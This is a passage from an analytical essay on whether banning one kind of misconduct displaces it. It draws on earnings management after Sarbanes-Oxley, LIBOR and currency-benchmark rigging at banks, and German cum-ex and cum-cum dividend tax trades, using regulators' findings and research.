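Both methods add $10 million in the second year. The optimistic estimate only delays the loss, because the company has to record the unpaid debts when customers default. The advertising cut saves $10 million but reduces the next year's sales by $15 million, so the company ends up $5 million poorer. The $15 million is an assumption, but it is reasonable if the company had been spending sensibly, because the advertising would then have brought in more than it cost. Cutting wasteful advertising would not leave the company poorer.

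In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, which Bartov and Cohen (2007) cite in *Mechanisms to Meet/Beat Analyst Earnings Expectations*, 80 percent of executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if it meant a small sacrifice in value.

### What the Act changed

The Act made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' reports, with heavy penalties for false certification. Companies had to assess their own financial controls. Auditors could no longer sell their audit clients nine kinds of non-audit services, such as bookkeeping. A new board began to inspect the auditors' work.

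These changes made it riskier to manipulate estimates but did little to discourage operating decisions made to reach a target. As Wilson points out in *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, auditors can reject aggressive accounting but can't change how a company operates. Cutting research to reach a target is also legal, as long as the company reports the spending correctly. The Act was mostly a patch, because executives still had as much to gain from reaching their targets. It did change incentives in one way, by requiring executives to return some of their incentive pay after serious misreporting.

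### The evidence for a switch

The standard source for the claim that managers switched methods is Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2008. It uses 87,217 annual observations of 8,157 nonfinancial companies from 1987 to 2005.

Such data don't show manipulation directly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated what each company's accruals would normally be and treated the remainder as suspicious. Total accruals are profit minus operating cash flow. For each industry and year, the researchers fitted this equation, with every term divided by the company's assets at the start of the year:

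accruals = a + b × change in sales + c × property and equipment + remainder

Suppose that b is 0.1, c is −0.08 and a is close to zero. The negative c reflects depreciation, which lowers profit without using cash. A company with assets of $100 million, including $50 million of property and equipment, raises its sales by $20 million, but customers still owe $5 million of that. Cohen and colleagues left such unpaid amounts out when calculating normal accruals, because managers can inflate sales on credit. Normal accruals are then 0.1 × 15 − 0.08 × 50, or −$2.5 million. If actual accruals are −$0.5 million, abnormal accruals are $2 million, or 2 percent of assets. For the overall trend, the researchers ignored whether abnormal accruals were positive or negative, because an estimate that raises profit in one year lowers it later.

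They measured real manipulation in a similar way, by estimating normal levels of three quantities from a company's sales. Discounts and overproduction should push production costs above normal and cash flow below normal. Cuts to research, advertising and administration should push discretionary spending below normal. They also added the three measures together.

| Measure | Yearly trend | 2000–2001, compared with trend | 2002–2005, compared with trend |
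|---|---|---|---|
| Size of abnormal accruals | +0.003 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Abnormal production costs | −0.002 (not significant) | +0.008 (not significant) | +0.032 |
| Abnormal cash flow | −0.003 | −0.007 | +0.007 |
| Abnormal discretionary spending | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.011 |
| Combined real measure | −0.005 | +0.033 | +0.041 |

Abnormal accruals grew for years, jumped during the scandals of 2000 and 2001, and then fell below their trend. The combined real measure had been falling slowly before the Act but was above its trend afterward. Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies had probably switched to real methods because these are harder to detect.

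Some companies had an obvious motive to inflate their profits. Among those that barely avoided a loss, abnormal accruals fell from 7.3 percent of assets before the Act to 5.2 percent after it, while the combined real measure rose from −0.114 to 0.010. Companies that barely beat the previous year's profit or analysts' forecasts showed the same pattern.

Before the Act, executives with many stock options they couldn't yet exercise tended to use accruals more and real methods less than other executives. Both differences shrank by nearly half afterwards, which also suggests that the people with the most to gain from a high share price changed methods.

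### Problems with the measures

The combined measure had already risen almost as much in 2000 and 2001 as it did after the Act, which weakens the claim that the Act caused the rise. But the measure is flawed, at least in the 2007 version, because it adds the three quantities even though manipulation should raise production costs and lower the other two. A company that cuts research therefore gets a lower score for manipulation.

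Reversing the signs of cash flow and discretionary spending makes the timing fit better. The separate figures in the table then add up to a rise of about 0.007 in 2000 and 2001 and 0.036 after the Act. Most of the later rise comes from production costs, which can also grow relative to sales when competition forces prices down. The same flaw may also explain why companies that barely reached their targets had lower combined scores than other companies, both before and after the Act, although they are the most likely to have manipulated their profits.

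Even with the right signs, an abnormal figure can have an honest cause. The company in the earlier example could have $2 million of abnormal accruals because it hid bad debts, or because several customers ordered in late December and hadn't paid by year-end. Cohen and colleagues examined 12 companies with very large abnormal accruals and found that more than half had big write-offs or restructuring charges. The others had mergers or fast growth in unpaid sales and inventory. Research spending can also fall because a project has ended.

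The average size of abnormal accruals in the sample was 11 percent of assets, or 6 percent after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. According to Gerakos and colleagues, the accounting scholar Ray Ball considers such estimates implausibly large. He also doubts that academics can find so much manipulation when auditors, with far better information, apparently can't.

The method is also poor at detecting a change that affects every company. If all companies in an industry cut research by a similar proportion, the estimated norm falls too, and little of the cut looks abnormal. Companies with larger abnormal accruals tended to have lower real scores, which Cohen and colleagues took as a sign of substitution. This is weak evidence because cash flow enters both calculations, so an honest company whose customers pay late will have higher accruals and lower cash flow at the same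 time.

### Trends without a comparison group

Even better measures wouldn't show what caused the trends. The Act as a whole raises the same problem as its two-day rule, because it covered US public companies all at once, just after the scandals. Many companies also had business reasons to cut spending after the stock market crash. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for economic growth, but they warn against attributing the changes to the Act alone. They also say their analysis can't show whether manipulation fell overall, so it gives no estimate of the displacement share.

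In *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality*, a review of nearly two decades of research, Crews and Wilson describe several studies with comparison groups. Companies worth less than $75 million were exempt from the Act's rules on auditing financial controls, and Iliev found that companies just above the limit had significantly lower abnormal accruals than those just below it. Lobo and Zhou found that abnormal accruals fell at Canadian companies that were also listed in the United States, and so had to follow the Act, compared with companies listed only in Canada. Belgian subsidiaries of US companies also had smaller accruals than other Belgian subsidiaries.

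These comparisons make it likely that the Act reduced accrual manipulation. As Crews and Wilson describe them, however, they deal with accruals and related measures of reporting quality, so they don't show whether companies cut research or offered discounts instead. The reduction may also be smaller than it appears, because other research in the review suggests that some companies disguised manipulation by converting more of their accruals into cash, which makes the accounts look normal to anyone using the standard method.

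Later studies of the switch from accrual to real manipulation have produced conflicting results. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) varied the sample, models and definitions, and added years after 2005. It only partly reproduced the original results, supporting many of the conclusions but finding that the opposite trends in accrual and real manipulation depended on some of the research choices. Companies' tendency to use less of one method when they used more of the other was also weaker after the Act, when they were supposedly switching. According to Crews and Wilson, both kinds of manipulation rose in some later periods and fell in others.

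Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose (2021), in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, give more direct evidence against the switch. Using data from 1996 to 2018, they found that real manipulation fell after the new regulations and stayed lower. Accrual manipulation also fell at first but later returned to its old level. If they are right, the displacement share was negative in the first years, because both kinds fell. The later return of accrual manipulation would then mean that the regulations became less effective over time, perhaps because managers and auditors became less careful as the scandals receded.

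This study uses the same general kind of estimates as the original and has no obvious advantage in separating the Act's effects from those of other events. It doesn't prove that there was no displacement. But reasonable choices about data and methods can reverse the sign of the main result, so the original trend is weak evidence of displacement.

### A test with individual companies

The Act also requires the SEC to review every public company's reports at least once every three years. If the reviewers have questions, they send a comment letter, which the company normally has to answer within ten business days. Companies receive these letters at different times, so researchers can compare recent recipients with other companies under the same law.

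*The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used data from 2004 to 2013 to study companies that received SEC comment letters. In the two years after a letter, companies had lower abnormal accruals and higher real manipulation. A comparison with companies of similar size that had received no letter found differences in the same directions, but these were less certain, since chance alone would produce differences that large about 8 or 9 percent of the time.

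According to *An Examination of Changes in Earnings Management after Receiving SEC Comment Letters* (2016), a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, companies changed their behavior only when an SEC accountant had raised an accounting issue in its letter. Letters from the SEC's lawyers had no significant effect. In the version published in 2020, Cunningham and colleagues narrowed this to comments about estimates and accruals. This is consistent with managers avoiding the particular method that the SEC had questioned. The shift was weaker at companies where large institutions owned much of the stock, possibly because these investors also watch how a company spends its money.

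The published version found no significant change in total manipulation. That suggests a displacement share of about 1, but the measures are too crude to support that figure. In the 2015 version, abnormal accruals fell by 0.6 percent of assets after a letter, while the real measure rose by 10 percent of assets. Taken literally, companies replaced each dollar of accrual manipulation with more than $16 of real manipulation, which makes no sense if they were trying to reach the same target. One reason for this implausible ratio is that the real measure counts some conduct twice, since a discount affects both production costs and cash flow. The real measure also varied about eight times as much between companies as abnormal accruals did. If the published version's measures were similar, accrual manipulation could have disappeared without noticeably changing the total.

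The companies that received letters may also have been different from the start. In the matched comparison, they scored much higher on real manipulation than the other companies even before the letter arrived. If the SEC tends to question unusually high accruals, these would often have fallen anyway, because accruals reverse. The published version used a more careful matching method, which should reduce this problem, and reversal alone wouldn't explain why real manipulation rose. The study is therefore better evidence of switching than the national trends are, though it gives little evidence of how much manipulation moved.

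### How much moved, and at what cost

Researchers can avoid relying on these measures by counting how often companies barely reach their targets. Bartov and Cohen found that after the Act, fewer companies met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by a cent. If managers had fully replaced accrual manipulation with other methods, this number should have stayed about the same. The decline suggests that total manipulation fell, unless investors had become so suspicious of companies that barely met forecasts that managers no longer tried as hard to do so.

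Managers' third option was to talk analysts into lowering their forecasts. Koh and colleagues found that this became more common after the Act, but Bartov and Cohen, who divided the years more finely, found that it became less common.

Even a small displacement share could be costly to shareholders. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* reports that the increase in real manipulation reduced the value of companies, and that investors were slow to notice. In the earlier example, the company loses $5 million for every $10 million that managers move from estimates to advertising cuts. False estimates also do harm, because people buy shares at inflated prices and a failing company can hide its condition for longer. No study described here measures both kinds of harm in the same terms, so we can't say whether shareholders gained or lost overall.

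The displacement share seems most likely to be between 0 and 1, since the letters suggest that some managers switched and the drop in narrowly met forecasts suggests that others stopped. The evidence can't distinguish a share of 0.2 from one of 0.8, and Espahbodi and colleagues' results would put it below 0. This case is too uncertain to be a main support for the claim that bans merely move misconduct elsewhere, though researchers often cite it.

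## Interest-rate and currency rigging at banks

Between 2012 and 2015, regulators fined large banks first for trying to rig interest rates and then for trying to rig currency rates. In 2025, the UK's competition authority fined several banks over trading in government bonds. Traders were already colluding over currencies and bonds years before the first interest-rate fine, so the order of the fines doesn't show that traders moved to a new market each time regulators closed off the old one.

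### How one estimate moved LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of what large banks said it would cost them to borrow from one another. It determined the interest on many loans and the payments on many derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a rate or price. *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (HM Treasury, 2012) estimates that contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it.

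Every day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11:00, but it didn't have to borrow at that rate. For US dollars, 16 banks gave estimates for loans of various lengths. The rate for each length was the average of the estimates left after dropping the four highest and four lowest.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, found that derivatives traders at Barclays regularly asked the colleagues who made these estimates to skew them. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) against the bank quotes emails about March 13, 2006, when the traders had about $80 billion in contracts that depended on that day's three-month rate and wanted the rate to be low. The employee responsible for the estimate replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90 percent instead of 4.91.

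Suppose all $80 billion would gain from a lower rate for three months. A fall of 0.01 percentage points would then pay the traders $80 billion × 0.0001 × ¼, or $2 million. Suppose also that four of the other banks estimate 4.89 percent, seven estimate 4.91 and four estimate 4.93.

| Barclays' estimate | The eight estimates that count | LIBOR | Traders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.91 | Eight at 4.91 | 4.91000 | None |
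| 4.90 | One at 4.90, seven at 4.91 | 4.90875 | $250,000 |
| 4.80 | One at 4.89, seven at 4.91 | 4.90750 | $500,000 |

In the last row, the calculation drops Barclays' estimate for being too low, but one of the estimates of 4.89 takes its place in the average. This is why traders sometimes asked for an estimate extreme enough to get "kicked out". An estimate below 4.89 gains them nothing more, so dropping the extremes limits one bank's influence on the average but doesn't eliminate it. Several banks can do more together. If four of the banks whose estimates count all lower them from 4.91 to 4.90, the gain is $1 million. Barclays' traders made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, mostly about EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro.

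The FSA found at least 173 requests for dollar estimates between January 2005 and May 2009. It checked 111 requests, and the bank's estimate was consistent with about 70 percent of them and inconsistent with 14 percent. Some of the matches could be chance, but the emails leave little doubt that many requests had an effect.

Barclays also lowered its estimates to avoid bad press. Each bank's estimates were public, and during the financial crisis journalists took a high one as a sign that the bank was in trouble. From September 2007 to May 2009, Barclays managers told staff to submit lower estimates.

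### How traders moved the currency fix

Pension funds and companies often ask a bank to exchange currency at a *fix*, a benchmark rate that the market will set later that day. The most widely used fix came from trades on an electronic platform in the minute around 4 p.m. London time. If clients want to sell pounds, the bank agrees to buy them at the fix and sells pounds in the market. It profits if its average selling price is higher than the fix, so it benefits from a low fix, and its own selling helps push the fix down.

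The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, accepts that banks can legitimately trade this way to manage their risk. Its *Final Notice* (2014) against Citibank objects to trading deliberately to move the rate and to sharing clients' confidential orders with rival banks. Sharing orders made manipulation safer, because a trader who sells early expecting the fix to fall will lose money if other banks are about to buy. In the chat rooms, he could find out whether they were.

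The FCA reconstructed an afternoon on which traders at HSBC and three other banks, starting at 2:50 p.m., told each other how many pounds they had to sell at the fix. HSBC told a trader at one of the other banks that it had £400 million to sell. At 3:42 that trader warned HSBC that a bank outside the group would be buying. A minute later he said he had traded with that bank himself, so that its purchases would no longer push up the fix.

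HSBC sold about £70 million before the one-minute window opened, while the pound fell from $1.6044 to $1.6009. It sold another £311 million during the window, and the four banks together accounted for 63 percent of all selling in that minute. The fix was $1.6003. HSBC made about $162,000, or roughly 0.04 cents on each pound it sold. Part of that might have been ordinary trading profit, but the traders had plainly tried to move the rate, and they congratulated each other afterward.

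### When the conduct took place and when regulators punished it

The FCA and the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), announced their first fines over currency trading on the same day in November 2014. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) brought the bond case.

| Case | Conduct | Punishment | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR and EURIBOR, Barclays | January 2005 to June 2009 | June 27, 2012 | £59.5 million (FSA), $200 million (CFTC) |
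| Currencies, five banks | January 2008 to October 2013 | November 12, 2014 | £1.115 billion (FCA), over $1.4 billion (CFTC) |
| Currencies, Barclays | January 2008 to October 2013 | May 2015 | £284.4 million (FCA) |
| UK government bonds, five banks | October 2009 to April 2013 | February 21, 2025 | £104.46 million (CMA) |

The misconduct in interest rates, currencies and bonds overlapped, although the punishments came one after another in that order. According to the regulators' dates, Barclays' traders were requesting false interest-rate estimates for about 18 months while its currency traders could exploit weak controls. The bond misconduct falls entirely within the period of the currency misconduct. Both the currency and bond misconduct had been going on for years when the FSA fined Barclays in June 2012, so the fine can't have started either.

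The bond case is the clearest example of late discovery. The CMA found that traders at Citi, Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Morgan Stanley and Royal Bank of Canada had shared sensitive information about prices in one-to-one chat rooms. Five pairs of banks did this, each on between 3 and 41 dates. The CMA issued its formal objections in May 2023, according to its *Anti-competitive arrangements in UK government bonds*, and announced the fines almost 12 years after the last exchange. Deutsche Bank paid nothing because it had reported the conduct. The CMA made no finding on whether the exchanges affected the market, so the case can't show how much harm, if any, the traders did.

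Even within a single scandal, the order of the fines can mislead about when the misconduct happened. Deutsche Bank paid $800 million over LIBOR and EURIBOR in April 2015 (CFTC, 2015), five months after the first currency fines. Someone who knew only the dates of the fines might think misconduct had moved from interest rates to currencies and back.

Discoveries tend to come in sequence because one investigation leads to others. After the currency fines, the FCA required some banks to check related businesses, including precious metals. Regulators also reward banks for reporting their own misconduct, so a bank already under scrutiny has a reason to search its old messages. UBS was the first to report the currency misconduct to the CFTC, within two years of its own LIBOR penalty. This process can produce a new scandal every few years even if all the misconduct happened at the same time and has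 since stopped.

Displacement may still have happened earlier. UK regulators began investigating LIBOR in 2009. The recorded bond exchanges began that year and so, according to CFTC (2014), did the currency misconduct at some banks. Traders who heard of the investigation might have looked for something safer. But the Bank of England also began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2009 to support the economy. It bought them through regular auctions, which some of the traders discussed in their chats. That new opportunity could explain the timing at least as well.

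### Misconduct after banks knew about LIBOR

American and British regulators criticized banks for failing to learn from the LIBOR cases. The CFTC found that some of the currency misconduct took place while the banks knew regulators were investigating LIBOR. The FCA said the banks hadn't dealt with the root causes in their currency business "despite our well-publicised action in relation to Libor", and increased their fines partly for this reason. At Barclays, the currency failings continued for more than a year after the LIBOR fine, according to the dates the FCA gave in 2015.

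This is good evidence that punishing one kind of rigging didn't quickly stop another. It is much weaker evidence of displacement, which would require currency rigging to have increased because of the action on LIBOR. The regulators didn't publish yearly counts of currency manipulation, and the examples they gave lack exact dates, so we can't compare the periods before and after June 2012.

The end date of October 2013 refers to the banks' poor controls, and traders may have made their last attempt at manipulation earlier. The date also roughly coincides with the start of the FCA's 13-month investigation. The CFTC says only that the misconduct continued into 2012 at each of the five banks. Some of the misconduct that took place while banks were "on notice" could therefore have come before the first LIBOR fine.

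The banks' own response did create an opening for traders to switch from rigging one benchmark to rigging another. After the Barclays fine in 2012, HSBC and Citi reviewed their role in setting benchmarks. HSBC prioritized benchmarks based on banks' estimates, and Citi started with LIBOR and similar rates before turning to others, including currencies. For a while, traders would probably have found the currency fix easier to rig than LIBOR.

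However, the people who could use this opening were mostly different from those who had lost the old exploit. Interest-rate traders profited from LIBOR, while currency traders handled orders at the fix. A currency trader's profit from a low fix was the same whether or not a colleague could still rig LIBOR. Misconduct could have moved if interest-rate traders had changed desks, or if managers had pressed currency traders to make up for lost profits, but the regulators' announcements describe neither. The banks could also run both schemes at once, just as executives could use backdated options and abusive trading plans at the same time.

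The record therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the misconduct was displaced. It would look much the same if no misconduct had moved and currency traders had carried on as before. The diffusion of benefits that police often saw around hot spots seems to have been missing, at least at first.

### Rules for honest estimates

The first remedy for LIBOR rigging was to supervise the people who made the estimates. Wheatley recommended in September 2012 that the government regulate both the banks that submitted estimates and the organization that ran LIBOR, and make deliberate manipulation a specific crime. Banks would have to keep records, undergo outside audits and support their estimates with data on actual transactions. The UK government accepted the recommendations in full, and new regulations took effect in April 2013.

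Wheatley considered replacing LIBOR but thought that doing so quickly could cause financial instability and large-scale lawsuits over existing contracts. His plan was mainly a patch, because traders would still gain from a favorable rate and their colleagues would still provide the estimates. However, his proposal to keep each bank's estimates secret for three months would give banks less reason to submit low ones to reassure the press.

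Rules against dishonest estimates are hard to enforce when an honest answer can fall within a range. This problem became central to the UK's criminal cases. Juries convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, in 2015 over LIBOR and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, in 2019 over EURIBOR. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025 in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

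The court held that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, that an estimate was false only if it didn't reflect the submitter's genuine opinion, and that the jury had to decide whether it did. The judge at Hayes's trial had instead told jurors that an estimate couldn't be honest if the bank had given any thought to its own commercial advantage. Hayes admitted that he had asked for favorable rates, but said he had only wanted ones within the legitimate range. The instruction prevented the jury from considering that defense. Palombo's judge made a similar error.

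The Supreme Court said there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes, and that jurors could treat a trader's influence on the estimates as a sign of dishonesty. It did not decide that he was innocent or that traders were free to influence the estimates. The case also did not concern the banks' fines. The FSA had fined Barclays for breaching its rules on market conduct and controls, which did not require proof of fraud.

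In October 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders and bank employees. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had referred their cases and found nothing to distinguish them from the first two (CCRC, 2026). Two days later the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that the judges would give their reasons later.

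These rulings have little bearing on displacement, because an exploit doesn't have to be illegal. One Barclays employee said he had changed estimates by 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points to suit traders, but believed the bank could still have borrowed at those rates. Whether or not that was fraud, it made LIBOR a worse measure of borrowing costs.

### Rates from actual transactions

The later remedy was to stop asking for estimates. Most versions of LIBOR ended after December 2021, and the main US dollar versions ended after June 2023. Their replacements are calculated from overnight loans already made. In the United States, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) is the median rate on overnight loans backed by government bonds, weighted by loan size. The UK uses SONIA, which averages the rates on unsecured overnight loans in pounds after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters by volume.

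This removes the exploit that the Barclays emails describe. A trader can't ask a colleague for a lower estimate if nobody makes one, and a bank can't make itself look healthier by submitting a low number. Investigators also no longer have to prove what an employee believed. The change is broader than a ban on one exploit because it makes every way of shading an estimate useless, including ways nobody has discovered.

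But traders still hold contracts that pay more when the rate moves in their favor, so they have a reason to influence it through trading. Even under LIBOR, according to the FSA, Barclays' derivatives traders sometimes encouraged colleagues to bid or trade in the money markets at rates that might influence other banks' estimates.

The currency scandal shows that basing a benchmark on real transactions isn't enough to prevent rigging, since the 4 p.m. fix was already based on them. The European Central Bank's currency benchmark was more exposed because it reflected a single moment, 1:15 p.m. in London. On one day described by the FCA, Citi needed to buy €83 million for its clients but raised its planned purchases to €542 million. In the last 15 seconds, it placed four increasingly large orders, each above the best price on offer. The fix matched the price of the last order, and Citi made $99,000.

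SOFR is protected mostly by the volume of trading behind it and by its calculation as a median, which a few loans at extreme rates barely affect. HSBC sold £311 million, worth about $500 million, during the one-minute window. That is less than 0.05 percent of the more than $1 trillion of loans used to calculate SOFR each day. A manipulator would need to make far more trades, probably at a loss, and could profit only if his contracts gained more than he lost on the trades.

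The switch to overnight loans was important for the same reason. The Wheatley Review's discussion paper explained that by 2012, banks were making fewer of the longer unsecured loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure. A three-month rate based only on those loans would have depended on few transactions, and a single bank might have been able to move it. Some contracts still need a rate that looks months ahead. A version of SOFR for these contracts uses futures prices, so its security depends on how hard those prices are to move.

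Neither remedy would have stopped the bond traders, who shared information about prices without using a benchmark. The closest thing to a common safeguard was a ban on the chat rooms traders used to collude. In December 2012, HSBC verbally banned its currency traders from multi-bank chat rooms. Citi did the same for its currency and local markets business in January 2013, the month of the last recorded exchange about bonds between Citi and Deutsche Bank. The timing may be a coincidence, since Citi didn't extend the ban to its whole markets division until October. Traders who want to collude can also use a private phone, which is harder for a bank to monitor.

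## German dividend tax trades and the rules that followed them

For years, banks and investors took billions of euros from the German treasury by trading shares around dividend dates, mainly through two schemes known as cum-ex and cum-cum. Germany tightened its rules in 2007, but cum-ex traders could get around the change by using a foreign bank. A second change in 2012 ended most of the cum-ex trading that researchers could observe. Cum-cum trading continued until a third change in 2016. Cum-cum was probably the larger scheme even before 2012, so its continuation does not by itself show that traders switched to it from cum-ex.

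### Two refunds for one tax payment

When a German company pays a dividend, 25 percent of it goes to the tax office, or 26.4 percent with a surcharge. A German shareholder with a certificate proving that this withholding tax was paid can subtract it from other taxes he owes, or get a refund if he owes less. Until 2012, the company paid the tax but the shareholder's bank issued the certificate, without checking whether someone else already had one for the same payment.

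In a cum-ex trade, a short seller sells shares he doesn't yet own with (*cum*) the right to a dividend and delivers them without (*ex*) it. He has two days to obtain and deliver them. Casi, Gavrilova and colleagues (2022), in *The Big Short (Interest)*, give an example in which shares worth €20 million pay a dividend of €1 million, taxed at 25 percent, and are then worth €19 million.

| Step (amounts in €) | Owner | Short seller | Buyer | Tax office |
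|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller sells the shares with the dividend | | +20,000,000 | −20,000,000 | |
| Company pays the dividend and the tax | +750,000 | | | +250,000 |
| Short seller buys the shares from the owner and delivers them | +19,000,000 | −19,000,000 | | |
| Short seller compensates the buyer for the missing dividend | | −750,000 | +750,000 | |
| Buyer sells the shares back to the owner | −19,000,000 | | +19,000,000 | |
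| Owner and buyer both claim a refund | +250,000 | | +250,000 | −500,000 |
| Result | +1,000,000 | +250,000 | 0 | −250,000 |

The buyer's bank treated the €750,000 compensation as an ordinary after-tax dividend, so it issued a second certificate. The tax office received €250,000 and paid out €500,000.

The owner has only what he would have had anyway, and the short seller has the entire profit. The buyer makes the false claim but only breaks even, so he has no reason to take part unless the short seller shares the profit with him. In a VoxEU summary of their research, economists conclude from this that cum-ex required collusion. They reject the popular explanation that traders came across a technical defect while looking for ordinary profits.

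### Lending shares to someone with a lower tax

Cum-cum trades let foreign shareholders avoid dividend tax that they can't reclaim. Under most tax treaties, they get back 10 of the 25 percent and lose the other 15. A foreign owner can avoid this loss by lending his shares to a German bank over the dividend date. The bank collects the dividend, claims the full credit, returns the shares and pays the owner a fee, which Germany doesn't tax. The name comes from the original form of the trade, in which the shares are both sold and delivered with the dividend.

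*Cum/Cum-Steuergestaltungen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, gives an example with a dividend of €1 million. The bank receives €750,000 and a tax credit of €250,000, and pays the owner a fee of €900,000, or 90 percent of the dividend. It also pays about 30 percent tax on its €100,000 profit.

| Who ends up with the €1 million | Foreign owner keeps the shares | German bank borrows the shares |
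|---|---|---|
| Foreign owner | €850,000 | €900,000 |
| German bank | €0 | €70,000 |
| German treasury | €150,000 | €30,000 |

The treasury loses €120,000 in this case, or €220,000 if the owner has no right to a reduced rate. This loss is tax that the foreign owner would otherwise have paid. Unlike in a cum-ex trade, the treasury never refunds more tax than it received.

The courts have also treated the two schemes differently. Germany's highest criminal court ruled in 2021 that cum-ex trading was criminal tax evasion. Whether a cum-cum trade is lawful depends on details such as whether the bank really became the economic owner of the shares and whether the deal had any purpose besides saving tax. Germany's highest tax court denied the credit in one such case in August 2015. According to the research service, the first criminal case over cum-cum did not begin to move forward until December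 2024, when a Frankfurt court allowed charges against five bankers.

### The 2007 act and foreign banks

The annual tax act of 2007 made the short seller's bank collect the missing tax. In the cum-ex example, the bank would take another €250,000 from the short seller and pay it to the tax office, eliminating his profit. But the rule did not apply to foreign banks, so the short seller had a strong reason to move his account abroad, where he could still make the full €250,000.

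This patch covered the trade only when it passed through a particular kind of bank. A parliamentary inquiry later counted 570 suspected cum-ex cases from 2009 to 2011, after the rule had taken effect. The available studies of trading begin in 2009 or later, so they can't show how much of the business moved abroad and how much stopped. The share that moved is unknown, but it was clearly well above zero if many of the later cases involved sellers who had previously used German banks.

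### The 2012 change

Since January 2012, companies have paid out the full dividend, and the bank that holds an investor's shares has had to withhold the tax and issue the tax certificate. Spengel (2020) describes this as a switch from net to gross payments.

In the example, the short seller now owes compensation of €1 million instead of €750,000. He sells the shares for €20 million, buys them for €19 million and pays the remaining million to the buyer's bank, which keeps €250,000 for the tax office. He makes no profit, and the buyer's certificate corresponds to tax the bank has actually withheld. This holds wherever the short seller has his account and however many intermediaries he uses. Like the replacement of LIBOR with rates from real transactions, the change removed something every version of the exploit needed.

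The VoxEU column reports a test of the effect using data on the 110 largest freely traded German stocks from 2009 to 2015. Dividends that companies paid out of capital reserves were exempt from withholding tax and therefore useless for cum-ex. The researchers measured how the difference between trading before taxable dividends and trading before tax-exempt ones changed after January 2012. This removes the effect of most other reasons for trading around dividend dates, as long as they affected both kinds of dividend similarly.

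Before 2012, the number of shares traded was about 29 percent higher than expected two days before a taxable dividend and 38 percent higher one day before. Privately arranged trades reported through the exchange's platform were about 304 percent higher than expected on the last day. After the 2012 change, taxable dividends no longer had a significant effect on trading volume. Share prices showed no sign of cum-ex trading even before 2012, as one would expect if the participants passed the same shares around in a circle.

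The researchers estimated that the trades in their data cost the treasury between €441 million and €1.085 billion over three years. Much cum-ex trading probably took place where they couldn't observe it. A few trades may also have continued. In a 2020 University of Mannheim interview, *Due to the Cum-Ex Deals We as Citizens Have Been Cheated Out*, Spengel explains why he thought cum-ex was still possible eight years later. The study is strong evidence that the main form of the scheme collapsed, but it can't rule out smaller variants.

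### Whether cum-cum replaced cum-ex

The volume study reveals little about cum-cum, because traders usually lend the shares instead of selling them. Casi and colleagues used share-lending data from 2010 to 2019 to estimate how many more shares than usual were on loan around dividend dates.

In an appendix on Germany, Casi and colleagues found that before the 2012 change, this excess lending was about 9 percent of all publicly traded shares, while excess sales peaked at 1.1 percent. A typical cum-ex trade adds to both figures, but a typical cum-cum trade adds only to lending. So even if every excess sale belonged to a cum-ex trade, cum-ex accounted for at most about 12 percent (1.1 ÷ 9) of the excess lending.

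That ceiling may be too low, because the sales figures could miss cum-ex trades arranged off the exchange. But the true share would have to be several times higher for cum-ex to be the larger scheme. Cum-cum also can't have begun as a replacement for cum-ex. It is a form of dividend stripping, in which an owner sells shares just before a dividend and buys them back afterward, and the German authorities have known about dividend stripping since the 1970s.

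Cum-cum trading may still have grown as a substitute for cum-ex. After 2012, excess sales fell but excess lending stayed about the same. If cum-ex had stopped and nothing else had changed, excess lending would have dropped from 9 percent to about 7.9 percent. The simplest reading is that cum-cum grew by roughly as much as cum-ex shrank. If the ban caused all of that growth, the displacement share would be 1.

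Casi and colleagues think the growth came instead from a recovery in dividends, which had been low during the financial crisis and the euro crisis. Higher dividends made cum-cum more profitable. Share lending also rose elsewhere in northern Europe at the time, which supports this explanation. If cum-cum would have grown just as much without the ban, the displacement share is 0. The data are inconclusive, partly because a change of 1.1 percentage points is easy to miss when lending varies from year to year.

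The schemes also weren't close substitutes. Cum-cum requires a foreign owner who wants to avoid a tax, and a bank that could find such owners had an incentive to serve them whether or not it also did cum-ex trades. But banks that lost their cum-ex business still had the staff and contacts for dividend trades, so it is plausible that some of them moved to cum-cum. Even complete displacement would have saved the treasury money, because in the examples a cum-ex trade costs it €250,000 and a cum-cum trade with a treaty investor costs €120,000. In that case, the share measured in lost tax would be about 0.5.

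### The 2016 rule

Germany's next rule also applied to cum-cum trades. Parliament passed it in July 2016 but backdated it to January 1. To claim the full credit, a taxpayer must own the shares for at least 45 days within the period from 45 days before the dividend to 45 days after it. During those days, the taxpayer must bear at least 70 percent of the risk that the shares lose value. The rule exempts people who receive no more than €20,000 a year in dividends.

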